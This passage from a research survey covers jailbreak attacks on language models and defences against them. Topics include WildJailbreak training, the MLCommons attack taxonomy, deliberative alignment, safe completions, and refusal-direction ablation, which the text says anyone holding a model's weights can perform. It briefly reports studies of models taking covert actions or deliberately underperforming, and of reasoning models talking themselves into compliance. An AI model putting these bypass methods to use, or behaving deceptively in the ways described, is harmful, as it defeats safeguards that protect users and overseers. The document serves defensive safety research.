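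Training on plain requests gave models little protection against WildJailbreak attacks, as mismatched generalization would predict. A model trained only on harmful jailbreak prompts resisted 99% of similar attacks but still answered almost a third of the plain harmful requests. It had probably learned to recognize jailbreaks rather than harm, since a model that recognizes harm should find plain requests the easiest to refuse.

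The model trained on both harmful parts had the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but it refused 54.4% of the harmless jailbreak-form prompts. XSTest, a more common test of false refusals, would not have revealed this problem. The model refused 10.0% of the plain harmless questions that sound dangerous in XSTest, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four parts.

The harmless prompts also seem to have improved safety against other jailbreaks. DAN-style attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time against the model trained on both harmful parts and 14.0% against the one trained on all four parts. The training sets may also have differed in size, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the attacks succeeded just 16.0% of the time against the model trained on only the two jailbreak-form parts. A likely explanation is that WildJailbreak prompts don't look much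 like DAN prompts, but the harmful requests inside them are more similar.

Safety training on this scale had little effect on general ability. The model trained on all four parts scored slightly lower than the model with no safety data on one test of following instructions, and higher on another. The amount of safety data also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 150,000 general instructions, adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples helped considerably, but it took up to 60,000 to raise the combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones above 95%.

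All of these tests used new variants. The model had not seen the 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts, but they came from the same process and the same pool of tactics as its training prompts. *ReSI* (2026), which describes a later training method that uses WildJailbreak, also treats this test set as "in-distribution". The DAN-style prompts are a harder test because they came from a different source, but people were sharing such prompts widely in 2023, so the chat logs very probably contained many of the same tactics. The researchers did not withhold a family of tactics from training to see whether the model would resist it, and the attacks did not adapt to the trained models.

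### Later models trained on the data

Tests of later models suggest that the 1.7% attack success rate does not carry over to every model trained on WildJailbreak. Some of the evidence comes from Chang and colleagues' experiment with 150 small models. Their safety data included WildJailbreak, and about 2,000 of their 3,212 test jailbreaks also came from it, though they removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data.

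For reference, Chang and colleagues also tested three published versions of OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute model whose training recipe they followed. The versions come from successive stages of training. The first stage includes the safety examples, the second trains the model on preferences, and the third uses reinforcement learning.

| OLMo 2 1B after | Jailbreaks not refused | Plain harmful requests not refused | Harmless prompts refused |
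|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | 24.8% | 14.7% | 44.3% |
| Preference training | 38.7% | 22.8% | 30.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 22.8% | 30.0% |

After the later stages, the model answered more prompts of every kind. It lost some of its resistance to jailbreaks and became more useful on harmless prompts, many of which came from tests designed to provoke false refusals. Developers who measure jailbreak resistance right after safety training may therefore overestimate the finished model's resistance.

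These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, because OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than Llama 2 7B, and Chang and colleagues counted every coherent response that was not a refusal, even if it was harmless. But most of the test jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak itself, so unfamiliar techniques cannot explain most of the failures.

Results for a larger model support the same conclusion. *SafeChain* (2025) describes a safety-training set, built from WildJailbreak instructions, for models that reason before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports tests of Qwen3-32B after training on SafeChain. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time, GCG strings 39.0% and PAIR attacks 70.7%. GCG and PAIR are older than WildJailbreak, but they produce prompts by automated search, whereas the WildJailbreak tactics came from people. The high rate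 for PAIR suggests that training on human tactics may not protect a model against prompts that another model has refined. The test sets also contain different harmful requests, which could explain part of the difference.

Safety training does not seem to work better when it leaves out disguised requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that researchers trained only on plain harmful requests. After this training, three kinds of attack succeeded much less often, but the models resisted WildJailbreak prompts less well. The paper concludes that safety training of this kind also needs adversarial examples.

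Researchers have also used the harmless half of the jailbreak-form prompts as a test. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, uses them to check whether a new training method makes models refuse too much.

### A taxonomy for testing

WildJailbreak combines any disguise with any request, and the MLCommons benchmark also treats the disguise and the request separately. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the benchmark's taxonomy, which sorts attacks by how the attacker changes a single prompt.

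MLCommons (2026) argues that informal collections of attacks make it hard to justify claims about coverage. If one company tests mostly role-play and another mostly ciphers, their scores don't measure the same thing. A model can also appear to improve from one year to the next because the mix of attacks has changed.

The taxonomy has four families, each with two categories.

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
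|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Edits to one prompt; edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | Changes how the text is represented or packaged | Encodings and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules, or gives it a role | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Creates a misleading context or builds the request from pieces | Framing and deception; assembly of fragments |

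These categories divide into 17 narrower types, and each prompt belongs to exactly one of them, according to its dominant mechanism. This makes results easy to count but discards information about which tactics appear together. The user prompts that Jiang and colleagues analyzed contained about six tactics each, and a single label would record only one.

The taxonomy is a pattern-level scheme, although it refers to "mechanisms", because it is supposed to classify prompts only by what an observer can see in them. The perturbation family does not quite follow this rule because it separates edits made by hand from edits found by automated search, so two identical prompts could belong in different categories. Hong and colleagues also note that the taxonomy mixes ways of constructing prompts with ways of searching for them.

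### The benchmark and the resilience gap

MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, applies this taxonomy to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The organizers chose them mainly by number of downloads. Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B are relatively small. The other five are Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

The test starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. To choose them, the organizers tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They looked for those that at least two models had answered unsafely but most had handled safely, so that an attack would have some safe behavior to overcome. Human reviewers made the final choice.

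The organizers implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the automated judges could not assess it properly. For most hazards, the judges counted a response as unsafe if it treated the harmful behavior as acceptable or gave information that would materially help someone carry it out.

The main measure is the resilience gap:

RG = S_baseline − S_attack

S_baseline is the percentage of safe responses to the plain requests, and S_attack is the percentage under attack. Averaged over the eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

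That average hides a large difference between small and large models. Maple and colleagues report a mean gap of about 21 points for the three small models. If each model counts equally, the mean for the five large models must be close to zero. The three models that were safer under attack, and so had negative gaps, were all large: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The gap for GPT-OSS 120B was 3.3 points.

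Familiar techniques were still the most effective. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which place the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct overrides and perturbations ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, not far above the baseline.

The attacks also reduced the differences in unsafe response rates between hazards. Without an attack, the models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of requests about violent crimes and 20.31% of requests for sexual content. Under attack, the rates were 16.67% and 17.67%. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models no longer recognized the disguised requests, so unsafe responses increased most for the hazards they normally refused most often.

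### Why some models were safer under attack

Negative gaps are new to this benchmark. When MLCommons tested 39 models for an earlier version, all of them did worse under attack than without it. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the change does not show that models in general have become safer.

Maple and colleagues offer four explanations: robustness, misunderstood prompts, errors by the judges, and refusal of anything that looks like a jailbreak. Some fit the results better than others, but the results do not show which are correct.

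Robustness in the usual sense would bring the gap close to zero but not below it, because a model that identified the request behind every disguise would treat it the same as the plain version. To be safer on disguised requests than on plain ones, a model has to react to something the disguise adds. This can be more than a crude shortcut, since a disguise is also evidence of bad intent. A model could reasonably answer a borderline question asked plainly but refuse it when it comes with instructions to ignore all rules.

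Misunderstanding the prompt seems less likely as a general explanation, since only large models had negative gaps, and they should be better at decoding and following complicated instructions. It could still apply to some attacks.

Judging errors are a more serious possibility. Maple and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 859 responses and found that the judges flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Those rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the reported unsafe rate would be at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The 859 responses were probably harder to judge, perhaps because fewer of them were outright refusals. If so, a negative gap could appear when a model answers plain requests with careful explanations, some of which the judges wrongly flag, and answers jailbreaks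 with flat refusals.

A small negative gap may also be due to chance. Each model's baseline depends on only 264 requests, so for a model with a baseline unsafe rate of 11%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about four points in either direction.

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that training can make a model answer a smaller share of jailbreak attacks than of plain harmful requests. Their model trained on both harmful parts of the data answered 5.7% of plain harmful requests and 0.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in jailbreak form. The model trained on both jailbreak-form parts, harmful and harmless, answered 20.8% of the plain requests and 2.5% of the attacks, a much larger drop in percentage points, and refused only 2.8% of those harmless prompts. The plain requests and the attacks came from different sets, so these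 differences are not true resilience gaps, but they show that a model can do better under attack whether or not it tends to refuse any prompt in jailbreak form.

Harmless requests in jailbreak form would help distinguish the two cases, but the benchmark has none. Maple and colleagues say they may later test separately for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form and refusals triggered by the hazard. For now, they recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability.

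They also suggest that refusing familiar jailbreak forms may block few useful answers. This is plausible for the most elaborate prompts, since few people put an innocent question inside several layers of jailbreak tactics. The 54.4% false refusal rate comes from synthetic prompts of that kind and probably overstates the effect on ordinary users. Refusing role-play prompts could block more useful answers, because many shared jailbreaks resemble ordinary prompts for games and stories, as Shen and colleagues found.

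A benchmark of known techniques can also overstate the protection a model gets from refusing the form of an attack. MLCommons takes its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, then selects the settings that worked best on three trial models. Each attack is a single message and does not adapt to the model's refusals. A model that had learned to recognize these forms would score well but could remain vulnerable to others. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' model trained on both harmful parts of WildJailbreak stopped nearly all of that dataset's attacks but failed against more than a third of the DAN-style ones.

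## Training models to reason about safety rules

A model trained on WildJailbreak has to infer its developer's rules from thousands of refusals and answers. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, instead teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3, reasoning models that write out their working in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

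Training models to reason about safety rules is a possible remedy for mismatched generalization. If a model checks requests with the same reasoning it uses for mathematics and code, its safety might extend as far as its abilities. o1 did better than its competitors on jailbreak tests in 2024. But eight months later, OpenAI researchers showed that o3 would answer a question about setting off pyrotechnics when it was worded one way and refuse when it was worded another way.

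### Turning rules into training examples

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) attributes many safety failures to two limits of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, with a fixed amount of computation, however difficult the request. They also had to infer the rules from labeled examples, which the researchers think makes it hard to handle unfamiliar attacks. Some earlier methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, started from written rules but used them only to produce labels and never showed the model the text during training.

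OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company's summary of the research, describes a procedure with five steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It takes prompts already sorted by safety category and puts the rules for the relevant category into the system prompt. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
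3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores these examples, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, chains of thought and answers that remain. The model can no longer look the rules up, so it has to learn to recall them.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, the judge scores the results against the rules, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

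OpenAI sorts the safety rules by kind of harm, so they form a content scheme. Developers have also used written rules to generate training data for separate classifiers, but here the chatbot itself learns to apply the rules.

Nobody has to write or label the example answers. Guan and colleagues consider this important because fewer people will be qualified to label answers as models improve. But without human labels, a judge that misreads a rule will pass the error on twice, through the examples it keeps and the rewards it gives. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the model's own judgment supplies the training signal, and that people check the results only afterward, when they can catch only the errors they recognize.

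### Decoding a request before judging it

OpenAI illustrates the method with a failed jailbreak. A user asked o1, in a letter-shift cipher, how to take untraceable payments for an adult website, and told it not to show the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request and noted that the user wanted to avoid the police and that the cipher was probably a trick. It then went through the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refused.

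Once o1 had decoded the request into plain English, the result was the kind of text that safety training usually covers. A reasoning model can try to decode any format it can read, whereas DecipherGuard needs a separate decoder for each one. This approach also satisfies safety-capability parity automatically, because the model that would answer the request also checks it.

A single example can't show how often this works, but Guan and colleagues report that deliberative alignment improves behavior in situations unlike the training data. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, based on other models. In its experiments, models trained only to refuse became much safer on unfamiliar attacks under best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers to the same prompt and keeps the best, as the number of answers rose. The paper concludes that these models already had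 the necessary safety knowledge, but that refusal training relied on superficial shortcuts and didn't reliably bring it out.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. If a model answers an attack safely 30% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one safe answer among eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, even if its refusals are mostly luck. The sampling result therefore shows that the model can produce safe answers, but not that it understands why they are safe. The paper's other experiments provide more direct evidence. Training models to reason from safety guidelines on every query improved their resistance to attacks unlike those in training.

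Mismatched generalization can also reappear in a model's reasoning. Many reasoning models think in the language of the prompt, so a model whose safety examples all contain English reasoning may have to apply its rules in a language it never practiced them in. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small project in which translating the example reasoning worked better than leaving it in English. It offers this mismatch as a possible explanation, not a proven one.

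### Results in 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It measured resistance to jailbreaks with the StrongREJECT test set and false refusals with XSTest. According to OpenAI, o1 improved on both measures and reached the ceiling on many of the company's hardest safety tests.

Training a model to resist jailbreaks and still answer harmless requests is harder than training it to do only one, because a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks like one. But XSTest's questions do not look like jailbreaks, so a good score does not show whether o1 refused harmless requests that used role-play or ciphers.

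The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the rules, since o1 was a stronger reasoner than the other models and differed from them in many other ways. Guan and colleagues examined the stages of their training separately and found that fine-tuning on reasoning about the rules gave the model a strong starting point, which reinforcement learning then refined. Mowshowitz notes that o1 also did somewhat better with more computation for reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning itself contributed.

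Mowshowitz's more serious reservation is that people had designed the jailbreaks in these tests against models that did not reason about rules, so attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to the new safeguard. The scores show how o1 handled known techniques, and a test can't measure further progress once a model gets the maximum score.

OpenAI soon extended the method to other models. Its *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, says that reasoning helps the smaller model follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get around them.

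*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* provides some of the clearest numbers on how far the training generalizes, but for covert actions rather than jailbreaks. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, though further searching still found misbehavior. The models also often recognized that they were being tested, and experiments showed that this recognition reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Nobody in these scenarios was rewriting prompts to defeat the training, so the result provides little evidence about adaptive jailbreaks.

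### What reasoning does about competing objectives

Deliberative alignment lets a model resolve the conflict between following instructions and refusing before it starts its answer. Prefix injection makes an ordinary chatbot begin by agreeing, but a reasoning model can reason about the request first. In the cipher example, o1 identified that the user's instruction to complete the request conflicted with the rules, and it followed the rules.

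Training a model to reason about safety rules does not remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety. OpenAI first trains the model only for helpfulness and adds safety later, an order that Wei and colleagues suspected was inadequate. The same model also writes the chain of thought, so a tendency to comply can affect its reasoning as well as its answer.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach found that after ordinary training on mathematics or code, reasoning models came to comply with harmful requests through their own reasoning, without an attacker. For example, they did this by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. The finding shows that more reasoning doesn't make a model safer unless training also affects what the model reasons about. It is not a failure of deliberative alignment, because the models' training on mathematics or code did not teach them to reason about safety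 rules.

Teaching a model safety rules may not remove the unsafe tendencies it had before. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, the model as it was before this training, and proposes a correction to apply while the model is answering.

OpenAI's own researchers found another weakness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that was slightly more suggestive of harm. In the published extracts of its reasoning, o3 treated the first prompt as a calculation and discussed the policy only for the second.

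A model can know a safety rule and be able to apply it, yet fail to do so because nothing in the prompt suggests that the rule is relevant. A user can cause this failure with neutral wording alone, without a cipher or role-play. Yuan and colleagues blame refusal training, which teaches a model to comply or refuse based on a prompt's apparent intent. They consider this approach especially unsuitable for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

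### Rewarding a safe response

Safe completions, the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5, keeps most of deliberative alignment, including the reasoning about written rules, but trains the model to judge what it is about to write. The example answers now come in three kinds: full answers to harmless questions, only general information where details would be dangerous, and otherwise refusals that give a reason and, where possible, a safer alternative.

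The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the safety of a response, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the rules. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the general explanation.

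Multiplying the two scores stops helpfulness from making up for serious harm. If OpenAI added them instead, a perfectly helpful but severely harmful answer would receive a reward of 1, the same as a safe but useless answer. Multiplication gives both answers 0. This addresses competing objectives more directly than reasoning alone, since it changes the reward for helpfulness. But the reward applies only during training. Afterward, the model still has a strong tendency to continue text and follow instructions, and there is no reward model to correct it.

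A graded penalty can also reward a slightly unsafe answer more than a safe one. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets a reward of 0.8, more than the fully safe explanation in the example above. This may partly explain why safe completions did slightly worse than refusal training on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing in a controlled comparison. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

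OpenAI rewrote its rules to match. The old policy on illicit behavior required models to refuse requests that resembled a search for advice or instructions. Under the new one, models consider whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so they may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not explain how to carry them out. Explicit intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

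Safe completions thus apply the main argument for output filters to the model's own training. The reward models still have to recognize dangerous details, and an attacker may be able to collect those details in small pieces that each look acceptable.

### Evidence for safe completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which they trained to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is closer to what users experienced, but it doesn't separate the effect of safe completions from the other differences between the models.

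Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. In the controlled one, safe completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer, while responses to harmless and malicious prompts stayed about as safe as before. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of the increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety information a 2. A model trained to explain its refusals will therefore gain a point whether or not the user finds the explanation useful.

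The researchers also paid outside reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers used their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a useful check on the automated ones. The second row gives the share of comparisons in which reviewers found each model's response more helpful than the other's, excluding ties from both totals.

| Human rating | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
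|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Preferred as more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns come from the controlled comparison, where safety improved slightly and helpfulness improved greatly. Reviewers also rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe, as opposed to borderline, after safe-completion training.

Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only unsafe responses, so they measure how severe failures were, not how often they occurred. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two kinds of training produced equally safe models, and safe completions were more helpful by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking's overall safety advantage over o3 in biology may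 therefore come more from its other improvements than from safe-completion training.

These tests used a sample of what people ask ChatGPT, including many prompts whose purpose was unclear, rather than a jailbreak benchmark. The results show that safe completions help when a user's intent is ambiguous, which is relevant to jailbreaks that present a request as research or professional work. They provide no evidence about ciphers, automated searches or attackers who study GPT-5's refusals and revise their prompts.

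*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give safe, informative responses. Its own method adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the model's refusals, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Reasoning models under newer attacks

In *More Thinking, Less Talking* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues agree that explicit safety reasoning makes models much more robust. But they warn that visible reasoning can leak harmful information even when the final answer does not, and can show an attacker how the model reaches its decisions. Seeing how the model decides would be especially helpful in an adaptive attack, since a bare refusal reveals much less about what to change. A company can hide the chain of thought from its users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

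Results for open-weight reasoning models vary with the training and the attack. Qwen3-32B remained vulnerable to WildJailbreak and PAIR attacks after SafeChain training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did only slightly worse under attack than it did without attacks in the MLCommons benchmark, which applied known techniques one at a time.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with deliberative alignment. Combining jailbreak techniques raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. They interpret this as evidence of mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle the techniques separately but not together. They also suggest that a complicated prompt leaves the model with less reasoning for safety.

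The test covered one model and only 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm. Every rate in the comparison is a whole number of sevenths, including these two (one-seventh and five-sevenths), so the researchers probably counted categories rather than individual responses. With only seven categories, a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The result shows that a model trained to reason about safety rules can fail against a combination of familiar techniques, as Claude v1.3 did in 2023. However, the test is too small to give a reliable success rate for gpt-oss-20b, let alone for other reasoning models.

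It also does not show why the combination worked. Shida and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's reasoning concerned safety, which would have tested their explanation. They had no version of gpt-oss-20b without deliberative alignment for comparison, so it is unclear whether the reasoning stopped many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded or hardly any.

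## Training against an internal effect that different jailbreaks may share

A role-play prompt and a string of gibberish look nothing alike, but both may stop a model from refusing by changing the same part of its internal state. If many jailbreaks have this effect, a developer could train the model to refuse despite it, and the training might also cover techniques not yet invented. Researchers have tried this on small open models and made several kinds of attack much less successful, but they disagree about how much the attacks have in common.

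### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations for the last token of a prompt are especially informative because by that point the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its answer.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in the space of activations controls refusal. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, calculated this direction from 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. If h(x) is the list of activations for the last token of prompt x at a given layer, the direction is the difference between two averages:

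r = (mean of h(x) over harmful prompts) − (mean of h(x) over harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. The dot product r̂ · h(x) measures how strongly a prompt's activations point in the refusal direction. To remove this signal from a harmful prompt, Yu and colleagues replace it with the amount typical of harmless prompts:

h′(x) = h(x) − (r̂ · h(x)) r̂ + c r̂

Here c is the average of r̂ · h(x) over the harmless prompts. The change affects only the component along r̂.

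Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 7) and harmless ones average (1, 3). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The refusal signal of the harmless average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. A harmful request at (7, 6) has a signal of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9. Subtracting 9r̂ leaves (1.6, −1.2), and adding 3r̂ gives (3.4, 1.2). The request now has the same refusal signal as the average harmless prompt, and only the part of its activations along r̂ has changed.

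Making this change inside a model is itself a strong attack, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it. With the change, Llama 3 8B answered 53.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.4%, and Gemma 7B answered 92.8%, up from 28.7%.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether ordinary jailbreaks do something similar. They used GCG strings, prompts refined by another model (PAIR), prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN), and templates written by people. For each successful jailbreak, they compared the activations with those for the plain request. On average, the shift pointed away from refusal, much more than chance would explain. When they reset the refusal signal to its usual level for plain harmful requests, the same jailbreaks mostly stopped working, and the models' scores on general tests hardly changed. The jailbreaks may still do other things besides removing this signal.

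### Refusing without the signal

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, removes the signal during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

1. The researchers draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data and calculate the refusal direction in each layer. They repeat this every four training steps, because training changes the activations.
2. They give the model harmful requests and, half the time, subtract the refusal direction in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
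3. They train the model to refuse these requests whether or not the direction is present.
4. They also train it to answer harmless requests, without touching its activations.

In outline, training minimizes the average of

L = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

with p = 0.5. Because the most obvious sign of harm is often missing, the model has to learn to use other signs. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

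The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary ones and 150 XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. The data included no jailbreaks, whereas adversarial training on written attacks needs a collection of tactics like WildJailbreak.

The table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests that produced harmful answers, averaged over three automated judges. "Refusal training" used the same data without removing the direction.

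| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| with refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| with ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| with refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
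| with ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| with refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| with ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training made Llama safer on plain requests but did almost nothing against GCG and PAIR. ReFAT cut the success of both by more than half on every model, so most of that gain came from removing the direction. ReFAT improved less on refusal training against human-written templates, and on Gemma it did no better.

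None of the four attacks appeared in the training data, so they are new techniques and a harder test than the variants used for WildJailbreak. But Yu and colleagues had developed their idea by studying the same four attacks on the same three models, so the test is not fully independent.

ReFAT also takes little compute. For each ordinary training step, it needs 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass through the model. A method that runs GCG throughout training needs about 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes, or about 1,000 times as many passes in total. (Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold reduction, which matches the forward passes alone.) Two other methods search for the most damaging change to the model's internal numbers and need about nine times as many passes as ReFAT. One of them protected Llama better than ReFAT did against GCG, which succeeded 9.1% of the time, but worse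 against PAIR and direct removal.

ReFAT changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. On 100 held-out XSTest questions, Llama and Gemma answered about as many as before, while the share Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. However, the training had included other XSTest questions, and XSTest does not measure whether a model refuses innocent role-play.

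Some GCG strings still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama. They often made it answer in Italian or very colloquial English, and Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the direction from more varied text. This may be mismatched generalization again, caused by the choice of prompts used to find the direction.

They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. Their evidence is that, in the last few layers, removing it weakened refusals more than nearly all of 99 random directions did. This comparison is weak because the activations have thousands of dimensions, so most random directions probably have little to do with refusal.

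### Evidence for a shared effect

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, first released in 2024. For each effective type, they averaged the difference in activations between the same requests with and without the jailbreak, and called the result a jailbreak vector. On four models with weak safeguards, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

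They then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model processed jailbreaks that had succeeded before, mostly of other types. Subtracting a prefix injection vector, for example, stopped a GCG string from working. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked, both with the full vectors and after the researchers removed the part of each vector that reflects the model's internal representation of a request's harmfulness.

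| Model | Jailbreak vector | Vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

On three models, hiding the harmfulness of the request seems to be a large part of what the jailbreaks share, but on MPT they mostly share something else. The size of the effect also did not predict which jailbreaks worked best. Evil Confidant, one of the role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tried, succeeded on 96% of requests with Qwen but reduced the harmfulness signal relatively little. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may recognize the harm and still not refuse, because of mismatched generalization or competing objectives.

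Subtracting the vectors lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points for Vicuna and MPT and by 16 points for Qwen. General damage to the model may therefore explain part of the near-perfect result on Qwen.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, also found a shared effect, but they describe it as activations leaving a bounded region instead of crossing from one side of a line to the other. They argue that earlier studies disagreed because many used only about 100 prompts of each kind. They used 32,507 prompts, including jailbreaks made by seven methods, and found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts in Vicuna 7B overlapped, with no straight line separating them. Plain harmful requests formed a cluster, and all seven kinds of jailbreak moved the activations out of it, most strongly in the early and middle layers.

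Their defense pulls unusual activations back toward the cluster. It replaces each number x with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

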